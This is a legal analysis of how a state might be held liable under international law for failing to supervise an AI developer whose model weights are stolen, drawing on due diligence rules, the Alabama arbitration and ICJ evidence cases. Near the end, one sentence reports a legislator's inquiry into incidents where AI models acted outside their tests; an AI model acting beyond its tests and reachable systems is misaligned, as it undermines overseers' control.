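Lawyers who work on cyber operations have argued for years over whether it is enough that a state should have known. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which a group of international law experts published in 2017 at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, says that it is. Its Rule 6 requires a state to exercise due diligence so that others do not use its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The experts applied this duty to constructive knowledge, where a state did not know of an operation but a reasonable state in its position would have discovered it. They did not accept a general duty to harden or monitor networks.

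Governments have been more careful. In 2021 a UN group of experts from 25 countries restated a norm that states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. In its commentary, the group expected a state to respond once it became aware of such an act or another state notified it in good faith. The norm is voluntary, and the word "knowingly" fits actual knowledge better than constructive knowledge.

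Several states, including the Netherlands, Finland and Japan, hold that a binding duty exists alongside the norm. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction that would make due diligence a general obligation. The United Kingdom took a similar position that year, reasoning that states would not call the norm non-binding if they already regarded it as law. In December 2020, New Zealand said it was not convinced that a cyber-specific duty had emerged. It also took the narrowest view of knowledge, saying that any such duty should apply only where a state actually knows of the malicious activity.

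These doubts matter more in a weights case than the number of states holding them would suggest, because two of those states, the United States and the United Kingdom, host leading AI companies or research groups and so are more likely than most to be respondents. A claimant against either would have to show that a general duty of prevention already covers the subject, without a special rule for cyberspace. Kreuzer defends a middle position. He rejects a rebuttable presumption of knowledge, under which a state would have to prove that it did not know, but accepts a "duty to have known". He discusses that duty together with a state's institutional capacity, which makes sense because what a government ought to find out depends on what its staff and powers allow it to find out.

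The scope of Rule 6 and the UN norm also helps the respondent, because both concern territory from or through which someone attacks another state. They fit well if the thief runs the stolen model on rented servers in the respondent's country to attack the claimant's hospitals. If the thief runs it in a third country, the claimant would have to rely on the broader principle of preventing serious harm.

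### Must a government look?

Counting constructive knowledge removes a government's incentive to avoid asking questions, but it seems to create a duty to monitor, which most states reject. The 2021 UN group wrote that nobody expects states to monitor all digital activity on their territory, and New Zealand said much the same. The reasons are partly practical and partly about privacy, since a state that must know everything that happens on its networks has an excuse to read everyone's messages.

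Neither reason applies strongly to AI developers. Few companies have models dangerous enough to matter, and the government can identify them and learn about their security by requiring reports and sending auditors, without monitoring private communications. Supervising a handful of companies is more like regulating nuclear plants than like mass surveillance. So a court could agree that states need not monitor cyberspace and still hold that a government should have asked a leading developer how it stored its weights.

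Environmental law offers some support for that. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary on preventing transboundary harm describes due diligence as including reasonable efforts by a state to inform itself of the relevant facts. The ICJ went further in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. It held that whether an activity carries a risk of significant harm depends on both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. It also held that states must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess that risk, and that the standard of diligence may become more demanding as knowledge improves.

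For weights, this would mean that even a fairly unlikely theft could be worth guarding against if the possible harm were very severe, and that a government could not excuse itself by saying it had never read the relevant research. RAND's catalogue of attack routes, for example, has been public since 2024, and a claimant would submit it as evidence.

The analogy has fairly serious limits, though. An advisory opinion is not binding, and this one concerned an environmental duty that the Court regards as established customary law. It also rested on an enormous amount of public scientific evidence that governments had endorsed. A private company's security arrangements are secret, and the likelihood of theft depends on plans that potential thieves hide, so there is no public record of the risk comparable to a temperature record.

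Whether a state should have known of the risk depends largely on how specific the foreseeable harm must be. By 2024 it was surely foreseeable that someone would try to steal the weights of some advanced model, so if that general risk is enough, nearly every government that hosts a developer should have known. The loss of a particular company's model through a contractor's laptop might not have been foreseeable, and if the law requires foresight that specific, hardly any government should have known except those that received a warning. *Bosnia v. Serbia* points to a standard in between, because the Court looked for a serious risk at Srebrenica and not merely for hatred in Bosnia, but did not require knowledge of the plan to kill. For weights, the nearest equivalent might be a foreseeable and serious risk at an identified developer, even if the state could not foresee the method.

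### The ship at Birkenhead

A claimant can avoid much of this argument by warning the respondent of the danger. The best-known example dates from the early years of modern international arbitration.

In 1862, during the American Civil War, the shipbuilders Laird were completing a vessel at Birkenhead, across the river from Liverpool. They called it No. 290. The American consul in Liverpool, Thomas Dudley, had concluded that the ship was for the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states. Britain was neutral, and its Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819 made it a crime to equip a warship for use against a friendly state. What followed took five weeks:

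- **23 June.** Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, wrote to the foreign secretary, Earl Russell, and enclosed a letter from Dudley.
- **30 June.** The government's law officers advised that, if the account was true, the ship broke the Act and the authorities should look into it.
- **1 July.** The customs commissioners reported that the vessel was plainly a warship. The builders did not deny this but would not discuss its destination. The commissioners saw no grounds for detaining it and suggested that Dudley take his evidence to the customs collector in Liverpool.
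- **9 July.** Dudley sent the collector a detailed letter. It was unsworn and largely hearsay, and customs officials found it insufficient.
- **21 July.** Dudley returned with sworn statements. William Passmore, a seaman, swore that the captain had recruited him for a ship that was going to fight for the Confederate government.
- **23 July.** Sir Robert Collier, a leading English barrister whom the Americans had consulted, wrote that the Act would be "little better than a dead letter" if the authorities did not enforce it here.
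- **29 July.** The law officers advised the government to seize the ship. It had left that morning, supposedly on a trial trip, and did not come back.

By the usual account, the papers had sat for several of those last days with the Queen's Advocate, Sir John Harding, who was mentally ill, and nobody else had dealt with them. The ship took on guns in the Azores, was named *Alabama*, and captured or destroyed more than sixty American merchant ships before a Union warship sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864.

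Britain and the United States agreed in the Treaty of Washington of 1871 to submit the dispute to five arbitrators. The treaty also set the test of knowledge. A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone from fitting out a vessel that it had "reasonable ground to believe" was meant for war against a friendly power. Britain did not accept that this had been the law in 1862, but agreed that the arbitrators should decide as if it had been.

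At Geneva on 14 September 1872, the arbitrators held that Britain had failed to use due diligence over the *Alabama*. They gave particular weight to its failure to take effective measures in time after American diplomats gave warnings and made official representations while the ship was being built. Britain's order to detain the ship came too late to carry out. The arbitrators also rejected the plea that British law gave the government too little power to act. Even the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, who disagreed with much of the award and refused to sign it, accepted that Britain was liable for this ship. Britain paid $15.5 million in gold for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other cruisers, the *Florida* and the *Shenandoah*.

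The arbitrators unanimously cleared Britain over another Confederate cruiser, the *Georgia*. Adams wrote to Russell about that ship only after it had sailed from Scotland in April 1863.

The customs officials did little while they believed Dudley's papers would not support a prosecution or a seizure under the Act. But starting an inquiry requires less evidence than convicting a shipbuilder. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it received a detailed warning and filed it away because it did not prove a breach of the national AI statute.

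The *Alabama* is an imperfect comparison for AI weights. A ship under construction cannot be hidden, and detaining the *Alabama* would have ended the danger from it, whereas no single order will make a stolen model safe. The model's developer is also a victim and not an accomplice. Because the arbitrators took their test from a treaty written for the occasion, the award does not prove that "reasonable ground to believe" is now the general rule. The award is useful to a claimant for its sequence of dated, increasingly precise warnings, recorded alongside the government's slow response.

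### What to put in a notice

Notice is a warning from one state to another that fixes the date from which the recipient cannot plead ignorance. No settled rule obliges a state to send one. Kreuzer finds states reluctant to commit to a duty to notify each other of cyber dangers, and sees only early signs of such a duty. But a state that means to sue has good reason to send a warning anyway. The 2021 UN group encouraged affected states to notify the state from which the harmful activity comes, and said the recipient should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. The group added that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it.

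A useful notice about a developer would probably contain the following:

1. **The developer and the model**, with the reason the sender thinks the model dangerous. Otherwise the recipient can say that it knew of poor security but not that anything important lay behind it.
2. **The weakness or the attacker**, in enough detail for someone to check. "A contractor's account can still read the storage system that holds the weights, two months after the contract ended" is something an inspector can confirm or refute in an afternoon.
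3. **The basis for the warning and how confident the sender is.** Dudley's sworn statements carried more weight than his letter, although both described the same ship.
4. **The measures requested and a date for a reply.** The measures should be ones that the recipient can take in that time.
5. **Proof of delivery to an office with power to act.** An email to an embassy's press attaché may prove very little. A diplomatic note to the foreign ministry, with a copy to the regulator, is much harder to disown.

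What a notice can prove also depends on how much time the government had to act on it. If the notice arrived a week before the theft, the claimant could not blame the government for failing to have the developer rebuild its systems, but it could still ask why nobody closed the contractor's account. The urgent and modest requests in a notice may therefore be more useful in court than the ambitious ones.

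A notice also helps less if the thief used a different method from the one it described. Suppose the sender warned about the contractor's account, but the thief bribed an engineer. The notice proves that the government knew of one weakness, and perhaps that it should have examined the developer more generally, but the respondent will argue that fixing that weakness would not have prevented the theft. The sender can reduce this problem by describing the overall risk as well as the particular flaw, and by asking for an inspection as well as a repair.

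### What a notice costs, and why vague ones fail

The details that make a notice useful also reveal how the sender got them. If the notice lists the attacker's servers and then leaks, the attacker may learn that someone is watching and move elsewhere. If it describes the inside of the developer's network, the respondent will ask how a foreign government learned this, and the answer may be that its spies broke in. The sender would then be accusing the respondent of lax security after taking advantage of it. A notice that describes an open route into a developer's network can also help anyone who obtains it break in before the developer closes the route.

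States therefore have good reasons to be vague, and may be willing to send only a sanitised warning, which leaves out anything that would reveal its source. But a vague warning may not establish that the recipient knew much. A letter saying that foreign actors are trying to steal advanced AI from companies in the respondent's country gives the government only public information and does not identify a company to inspect. If a state sent such letters about every developer in the world, a court would suspect that it was preparing lawsuits rather than trying to prevent thefts.

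Even repeated warnings about one identifiable danger can fail to prove that a state knew enough to be responsible. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1998), the London police had heard over several months about a teacher's obsession with a pupil and a series of disturbing incidents. The teacher later shot the boy and killed his father. The court asked whether the police knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, and found no decisive stage at which they did. That test comes from human rights law and is harder for a claimant to meet than the "serious risk" test in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. But a claimant who relies on a series of worried letters should expect the respondent to cite *Osman* and ask which letter should have made officials act.

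The sender can fix a vague first notice if the recipient asks for more. British customs found Dudley's letter of 9 July insufficient, and twelve days later he supplied affidavits. Britain was responsible for the delay after that. If he had refused, the government could have said that it offered to look at the evidence and received none. A respondent today that replies within days with sensible questions, and gets no answer, will have a good record to show a court. If it never replies, it will find it hard to argue later that the notice was unclear.

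Sending a notice also creates a risk for the claimant, because it shows when the claimant knew of the danger. If the claimant warned in March that thieves were about to take a model capable of attacking power grids, the respondent will ask what the claimant did to protect its own grid between March and the attack. The answer might reduce the compensation even if it does not defeat the claim. The respondent may also act on the warning by sending inspectors, ordering the developer to close the account, and keeping records of both. If someone steals the weights anyway, the respondent can cite the notice and those records as evidence that it acted when warned.

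## Who must prove the case, and to what standard

Suppose the claimant alleges that no inspector visited the developer after the warning. The respondent replies that one did, and neither state has a document to prove its account. The judges still have to decide the case, so the state that bears the burden of proof loses on that point.

### The party that alleges a fact must prove it

The ICJ normally expects whoever alleges a fact to prove it. This applies to respondents too, so a government that says it fined the developer has to prove the fine. But the claimant has more to prove, because it alleges most of the facts on which the claim depends.

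Argentina tried to avoid this rule in the *Pulp Mills* case, which the Court decided in 2010. It accused Uruguay of letting a Finnish company, Botnia, pollute the river between the two countries with a large pulp mill. Argentina argued that their 1975 treaty on the river called for precaution, which means acting against a serious risk before the science is certain, and that Uruguay therefore had to prove the mill harmless. The Court answered that precaution might affect how it interpreted the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It added, in paragraph 163, that a respondent should still co-operate by providing evidence it has that could help the Court.

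Argentina's argument would probably fail in a weights case after *Pulp Mills*. A claimant copying it would say that a model capable of helping someone build a weapon is so dangerous that its host government must prove it supervised the developer properly. The claimant could make better use of paragraph 163 by listing the inspection reports and letters it wants and asking for them at the start of the case.

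### When only the respondent could have the proof

The usual rule works badly when a claimant must prove that something did not happen. In the ICJ's *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo* (2010), Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled a Guinean businessman in 1995 and 1996 without the legal protections it owed him. The Court said the rule was not absolute, because the burden of proof varies with the type of fact in dispute. Officials who followed a procedure can usually produce documents showing that they did, while a claimant usually cannot prove that they skipped it.

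The Court cautioned that a missing document does not always prove that a state failed in its duty, because some duties do not normally generate documents and papers disappear over time. It also did not accept all of Guinea's allegations without proof, and found no evidence for the claim that Diallo had received death threats, which a public authority would not keep on file.

Human rights courts have gone further. In *Velásquez Rodríguez* (1988), which concerned the disappearance of a Honduran student in 1981, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot defend itself by pointing to a lack of evidence that nobody could obtain without the state's help. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar idea to deaths in custody. In *Salman v. Turkey* (2000), it held that where events lie wholly or largely within the authorities' exclusive knowledge, strong presumptions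 arise against them, and they may have to provide a convincing explanation. In *Akkum v. Turkey* (2005), it extended this to people found dead in an area that the security forces controlled exclusively.

These cases would help a claimant most if the government had put the developer's data centre under its own guard. Otherwise the comparison is weak, because a private company's files are not in the state's custody as a detainee is. Since Corfu Channel, the ICJ has refused to shift the burden merely because a state controls its territory. Human rights courts also relax the rule partly because applicants have no means of investigating a government. The respondent would point out that a claimant state may have intelligence agencies and its own AI experts.

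The ICJ has limited the reach of *Diallo*. In the genocide case between Croatia and Serbia, decided in 2015, Croatia argued that Serbia was better placed to explain events in territory it had allegedly controlled. The Court found nothing in the subject or nature of the dispute that justified reversing the burden of proof.

### Whether lax AI oversight resembles *Diallo*

A claimant would argue that lax oversight consists of negative facts, such as a regulator not inspecting, not answering a notice or not following up an audit, and that nobody can prove these from abroad. But regulators keep records of what they do. An inspection normally produces a report, an order has to reach the developer in writing, and a fine appears in someone's accounts. The events would probably also be recent, whereas the Congo had to account for detentions that took place almost fifteen years before the judgment.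 If a government says it supervised a developer for two years but cannot produce any record of it, the simplest explanation is that it did not.

The respondent has a good answer to part of this argument. The Congo held Diallo in its own custody and owed him specific protections, such as telling him that he could contact his consulate. Due diligence seldom requires such specific steps. No rule of international law requires a government to inspect an AI developer every six months, so a missing report does not by itself mean that the government breached a duty. The developer also holds most of the facts about security, such as who could read the storage system, which alerts went off and whether anyone closed the contractor's account. The government may never have collected this information, in which case it cannot produce it.

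The claimant could reply that the government, unlike a foreign state, can order a company on its territory to hand over records. This is usually true, and it is a reason to expect the respondent to try to obtain them. But the argument goes beyond *Diallo*, where the Court expected the authority to have the proof already.

The claimant may also argue that if the government never collected the information, it failed to act diligently. That could well be right, but only if the government had a duty to ask for the information. The claimant must establish that duty in law, because shifting the burden of proof cannot create it.

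A court that accepted the comparison with *Diallo* would therefore probably apply it to some facts and not to others.

| Disputed fact | Who probably has the evidence | How much *Diallo* would help the claimant |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator never inspected or gave orders | The respondent | A good deal, since inspections and orders normally leave documents |
| Nobody acted on the claimant's notice | The respondent | A good deal, once the claimant proves that the notice arrived |
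| The developer's defences were weak | The developer | Little, unless the developer had to report on them to the government |
| An intelligence agency knew of the attacker | The respondent, in secret files | Little, because the claimant alleges that something happened, not that it didn't |
| Someone copied the weights | The developer, and perhaps the thief | Not at all |

The resemblance is real for what the regulator did but weak for how the developer ran its systems. This helps the claimant more than it first appears, because the claim is against the government, whose inaction is the hardest thing to prove from outside.

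### When silence loses a case without shifting the burden

Even if the court leaves the whole burden on the claimant, the respondent takes a risk if it does not answer the claimant's evidence, as Albania found in the Corfu Channel case. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), written during the hearings in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, distinguishes the legal burden of proof from what some scholars call the tactical burden. The legal burden stays with the claimant throughout, but once the claimant has produced evidence that would persuade the court if unchallenged, the respondent must attack that evidence, bring its own, offer another explanation, or accept a higher risk of losing.

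Myanmar complained that The Gambia was reversing the burden of proof by listing signs of genocidal intent and expecting Myanmar to explain them away. *Proving Genocide* rejects this complaint on the ground that such signs are ordinary evidence and create no presumption. The same reply would work in a weights case. If the claimant proves that it sent a detailed notice, that the respondent never replied and that a thief used the route described in the notice, the respondent has no legal duty to show what its regulator did, but it would be unwise not to.

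### Proving that supervision would have made a difference

The burden can also shift to the state in breach after a court has found the breach. In 2005 the ICJ held that Uganda had failed to prevent abuses in Ituri, the Congolese district that its army occupied. When the Court assessed reparations in February 2022, it held that Uganda had to prove that a particular injury in Ituri did not result from that failure, and that without such proof Uganda might owe reparation for it.

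Bosnia had no such help in 2007. The ICJ found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, but it did not order compensation because nobody had shown that action by Serbia would have averted the killings.

Under the approach in Bosnia's case, the claimant in a weights case would have to show that proper supervision would have stopped this thief, which is hard if the thief worked for a capable state. Under the Ituri approach, the respondent would have to show that the theft would have happened anyway. The claimant will cite Ituri, but the Court tied that ruling to Uganda's status as an occupying power, which owed a duty of vigilance over everyone in the district. An ordinary AI regulator has much less control than an army has over occupied land. Bosnia's case is probably the closer guide, so a claimant could prove a breach and still receive no compensation for the damage.

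### Courts that do not name their standard

The ICJ's Statute and Rules do not specify how convinced the judges must be. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal paper on the website of the Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, identifies at least five standards of proof in the Court's practice. It adds that the parties learn which one applied only when they receive the judgment.

Judge Rosalyn Higgins made the best-known complaint about the Court's unstated standard of proof in *Oil Platforms* (2003). The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and pleaded self-defence against attacks on shipping. It therefore had to prove that Iran had fired a missile at one ship and laid the mine that damaged another. The Court found the evidence about the missile insufficient. Other mines in the area bore serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, but the Court considered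 this highly suggestive rather than conclusive evidence that Iran had laid the mine. It never said how much evidence would have been enough. Higgins objected that the UN's principal court should tell states what standard of proof applies to each kind of fact. She thought the only safe conclusion was that a graver charge calls for more confidence in the evidence.

The complaint still seems fair more than twenty years later. *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ* (Bills, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reviews the Court's cases, finds that the Court uses standards inconsistently and explains them poorly. It does find a rough pattern, in which the Court asks for "conclusive" or "fully conclusive" evidence when the allegation is grave, and for "sufficient" evidence in other disputes, where it has more room to be flexible.

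The wording in several cases gives an idea of the range:

| Case | What one party had to prove | The wording used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trail Smelter* (1941) | Injury from a private smelter's fumes | "clear and convincing evidence" | Some damage proved, none for the last three years examined |
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Albania's knowledge of the minelaying | "no room for reasonable doubt" | Proved |
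| *Oil Platforms* (2003) | Iran's responsibility for attacks on two ships | "not sufficient" and "not conclusive" | Not proved |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) | Genocide, and Serbia's responsibility for committing it | "fully conclusive" | Genocide proved at Srebrenica, but not that Serbia committed it |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007) | Failure to prevent genocide | "a high level of certainty" | Proved |
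| *Pulp Mills* (2010) | Uruguay's lack of due diligence over pollution | "no conclusive evidence" | Not proved |

*Trail Smelter* looks like an attractive precedent for a weights claim because it also concerned a private company. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause such injury if the consequences are serious and the proof is clear and convincing. The tribunal took the phrase "clear and convincing" from American law, where it means a standard higher than the balance of probabilities but lower than the criminal standard.

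But the tribunal applied the phrase to the injury. It did not have to decide what Canada's government knew or whether the government had been careless, since Canada had accepted an arbitration meant to settle the damage. A claimant could cite the case on the standard for proving harm, but it is much weaker authority on the standard for proving what a government knew.

*Pulp Mills* is closer to a claim about supervision and less favourable to a claimant. Argentina argued, roughly, that Uruguay had supervised a private plant badly, and the Court still looked for "conclusive evidence". The Court may have been describing how weak the evidence was rather than setting a standard. But the respondent would certainly quote the phrase, and the claimant could not assume that an accusation of carelessness automatically lowers the standard of proof.

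### Two standards for the same killings

*Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) contains the ICJ's clearest statement that the standard of proof depends on the accusation. Bosnia argued for a balance of probabilities because the case was not a criminal trial. Serbia argued that such a grave charge required proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The judges largely sided with Serbia (para. 209). They required fully conclusive evidence both that genocide had taken place and that Serbia was responsible for committing it.

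In paragraph 210, the Court required a high level of certainty "appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" for the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide and punish those responsible. The Court did not say how far this falls below full conviction, but "high" means that Bosnia had to do more than be slightly more believable than Serbia.

In *Bosnia v. Serbia* both accusations concerned the same deaths. The standard differed because accusing a state of killing people is graver than accusing it of failing to stop others from killing them. If that reading is right, the claimant's standard depends more on what it says the government did than on the number of victims. That would help a claimant in a weights case if someone had used the stolen model in an attack that killed thousands, because the respondent would surely argue that the case was of exceptional gravity and required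 fully conclusive proof.

### What *The Gambia v. Myanmar* kept and changed

The Court had an opportunity to rethink its approach in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. Adnan recounts in *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* that, at the hearings in January 2026, both states accepted that the judges had to be fully convinced of genocide but disagreed about what that meant. The Gambia's counsel distinguished this standard from proof beyond reasonable doubt, which he said was a formula from common-law criminal trials that the Court had never adopted. Myanmar's counsel answered that the two were comparable and that The Gambia avoided the criminal formula because it could not meet it.

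The judgment of 19 November 2026 covers the burden of proof in paragraph 79 and the standard in paragraph 80. In *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Marko Milanovic finds that the one clear departure from earlier cases concerns the duty to prevent genocide. On evidence, the Court mostly restated its old positions. According to Milanovic, it affirmed that proof of genocide must be fully conclusive and that the certainty required depends on the seriousness of the allegation, although Judge Charlesworth had invited it to take another course. Milanovic considers the standard indistinguishable in practice from proof beyond reasonable doubt, and believes it would also apply to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

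The standard of proof is separate from the rule of inference, which says when judges may conclude one fact from others. *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (Martin, 2026) complains that public debate confuses the two. Under the rule of inference for genocide, judges may infer the intent to destroy a group from a pattern of conduct only if that intent is the "only reasonable inference". The Court discussed how to establish intent in paragraphs 381 to 389 and kept this test. It then examined the discrimination and hate speech against the Rohingya, the selective attacks on their villages, the sexual violence, the targeting of children and the scale of the campaign. In paragraphs 444 to 468, it considered whether other inferences explained Myanmar's conduct.

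The Court also clarified that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent, so an army can mean both to drive people out and to destroy them as a group. Klamberg (2026) writes in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that the judges agreed on this but disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed. Klamberg wants courts to ask whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent.

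Critics have called the test too strict and the majority's application of it too lenient. Before the judgment, Adnan argued that the test favours respondents, because a government accused of atrocities can nearly always offer another explanation, such as counter-terrorism or a loss of control over its troops. The six dissenting judges thought that the majority had been too generous to The Gambia. According to EJIL: Talk!'s summary of their joint opinion, the majority kept the test's wording but treated the evidence substantially more flexibly, which blurred the line between genocide and ethnic cleansing. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany (2026), in *A Landmark Judgment That Unsettles the Law of Genocide*, make a similar criticism and doubt that the blurring will strengthen protection against genocide. Milanovic thinks the dissenters' description is partly true but considers the majority's approach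 legitimate on the whole.

A claimant should not rely too heavily on that flexibility. Six of fifteen judges rejected it, and the Court's membership changes. The majority also had a large body of evidence from UN investigators, and nobody is likely to assemble anything comparable about a stolen model.

Klamberg's two questions would be useful in a weights case, though, if the claimant tries to prove actual knowledge by inference. Suppose a regulator was sent an alarming audit and did nothing, and the respondent explains that the regulator had too few staff. The evidence may support that explanation, but the explanation does not exclude knowledge, since an overworked official can still know that a developer's security is bad. If the respondent says instead that the audit went to a disused address, that would exclude knowledge, and the court has to find out whether it is true. Adnan's worry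 applies here as well, because almost any government can blame bureaucratic muddle. That explanation helps much less against a claim of constructive knowledge, because a ministry that loses its own audits probably should have known of the danger even if it did not.

### The standard a claim of poor supervision would probably face

No precedent fixes the standard of proof for a claim that a government failed to supervise an AI developer. The ICJ would probably require convincing evidence, which is more than a balance of probabilities and less than the fully conclusive proof it requires for genocide itself. Paragraph 210 of *Bosnia v. Serbia* requires a high level of certainty, appropriate to the allegation, to prove that a state failed to prevent genocide, and proving that a state failed to prevent a theft should not require more.

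Some of the precedents support a stricter view. The Court required certainty beyond reasonable doubt when it inferred Albania's knowledge, even though the breach it found was only a failure to warn. A claimant that relies on inference to prove actual knowledge may face the same requirement. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* offers little guidance on how much less proof might be enough for a failure to prevent. According to *THE COURT FINALLY SAID THE WORD* (Amos, 2026), the Court found that Myanmar took no steps against a serious risk of genocide that it knew or should have known about. But the Court had also found that Myanmar committed genocide, so the case barely tested the lower standard.

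Who the respondent is may also matter. Bills attributes the Court's caution in high-stakes cases largely to its sensitivity to states' interests and reputations. The judges might therefore be cautious about ruling against a leading AI power when a very large sum is at stake, even if the accusation is only one of carelessness. They would be unlikely to admit this, and the claimant could do little except bring more evidence than it thinks it needs.

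A respondent would resist a mere balance of probabilities as the standard of proof because the claim has four parts, and the whole may be unlikely even if each part is probably true. The parts are the theft, the respondent's knowledge, its failure to act, and the resulting harm. If each were 80% likely and independent of the others, all four together would be only about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The objection is fair even though courts do not multiply percentages and the parts are not really independent, since proof of an easy theft also makes it more likely that somebody had noticed the weak security.

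Collusion would be harder to prove than poor supervision, because the accusation is graver, so the court would want more certainty, and because it requires more facts. The claimant would have to connect an official with the thief and show that the official meant to help. For poor supervision, it needs to prove only what the government knew or should have known and what it left undone. The United Kingdom failed to prove that Albania had connived in the minelaying, and Bosnia failed to prove that Serbia had committed genocide or been complicit in it, but both won on the lesser accusation.

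A claimant can plead both, but would be sensible to build the case on supervision and add collusion only if it has direct evidence. Evidence too weak to prove collusion may still be useful. If an official met the thief twice before the theft, the meetings may not prove that the official helped, but they could make it hard for the government to deny having heard of the attacker.

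## Public evidence of weak oversight and how courts weigh it

A claimant that cannot see the respondent's files has to start with public sources such as newspapers, officials' remarks, company reports and statutes. The ICJ will consider nearly all of this evidence, so the parties mostly argue about its weight. In paragraph 227 of *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Court said that a report's value depends on whether its source is neutral or partisan, the process that produced it, and its character, for example whether it contains a statement against interest. On the second test, a careful, court-like inquiry carries much more weight than an anonymous press report. In paragraph 61 of *Armed Activities* (2005), the Court had said that it would be cautious with material prepared for the case or drawn from a single source, and that it preferred evidence written at the time of the events by people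 with direct knowledge.

These tests measure reliability. A claim that a state failed to secure AI weights faces a further difficulty, because most public information about AI security is about companies, not governments.

### Newspapers, and stories with one source

The ICJ relied on press coverage in the Tehran hostages case of 1980. Iran did not appear, and the world's media had covered the seizure of the embassy closely. The Court found the reports "wholly consistent and concordant" on the main facts, and noted that the United States had given Iran the information and Iran had not denied it.

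The Court was stricter in *Nicaragua* (1986), holding in paragraphs 62 and 63 that press articles can support other evidence of a fact but cannot prove it alone. It also warned that widespread reports may all come from one source, in which case they carry no more weight than that source. The Court applied this warning against the United States in *Oil Platforms* (2003). American counsel had cited shipping and defence publications to show that Iran had attacked a tanker, but the judges could not tell what sources the publications had relied on.

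The best-known press report on the security of AI developers has the same weakness. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on the RAND scale, able to keep out criminal gangs but not skilled state attackers. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

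Other outlets repeated the story within a day, including EconoTimes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). A claimant who filed twenty such articles would still be relying on the same two anonymous sources. Retelling also introduces errors. The summary at the top of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3, but the article itself puts them "at or below" it. That difference could matter if the thief was a criminal gang.

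A claimant should therefore try to obtain the reviews themselves and find out who commissioned them. If a US agency commissioned or received them, they would be direct evidence of what the government knew. If a private client ordered them and kept them secret, they would be evidence only about the companies. The claimant would also want to know what sources the reviewers used, since they lacked internal access. If the reviewers worked mainly from the companies' publications, the reviews and those publications do not corroborate each other.

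Press reports are more useful for constructive knowledge. The *Nicaragua* judgment allows a court to use them to show that a fact was publicly known, and a ministry that oversees AI can be expected to read the news. On this argument, even an inaccurate article would count if it were serious enough that a reasonable official would have asked the company about it, and an article in the Financial Times probably is. It cannot help with a theft that happened before it was published, but there are older reports. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June of that year that Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from leading developers and found their protection against espionage very weak. The claimant would ask what Gladstone told those agencies and when.

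### What officials have admitted

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held that statements by high-ranking political figures have particular value as evidence when they acknowledge facts unfavourable to their own state, and that a court may treat them as a form of admission (para. 64). It also held that a statement carries more weight if it appears in an official record than in a newspaper or a book (para. 65).

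The bluntest remarks about AI security come from people who have left office. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, told the Financial Times that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that the developers could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Neither statement binds the United States, because neither woman represented it when she spoke. Neuberger's statement is also an opinion, and in *Nicaragua* the Court declined to treat witnesses' opinions as evidence.

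Former officials can still be good witnesses to what they saw in government. David MacMichael, who had worked for the CIA, testified for Nicaragua. When the American judge questioned him, he agreed that Nicaragua had been involved in supplying arms to the Salvadoran rebels in late 1980 and early 1981. The Court cited this answer, which hurt Nicaragua's case, in its finding on the arms traffic. In a weights case, Rosen's most useful remark may be "We have been warning about this for years", which Faisal quotes. If some of those warnings went to serving officials, there may be dated memos, and she could testify about who received them. If they went only to companies and conferences, the remark adds little.

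Serving officials have said more about what a thief could gain from developers' weights than about how well developers guard them. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. If a theft occurred after that date, the warning would make it hard for the United States to argue that it thought these companies held nothing dangerous, but it would not show that the agency knew of a weakness in anyone's defences.

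Legislators are a less certain source of evidence. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a demand that Anthropic provide information about security incidents in which its models had acted outside their tests. In a later letter, his office listed questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone had warned it beforehand and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A legislature is an organ of the state, but one member cannot make admissions for it. The claimant could use the letter to argue that the right questions had already been put in writing and that agencies with stronger powers should have asked them, while the respondent could present the same letter as evidence of oversight.

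### What developers publish about themselves

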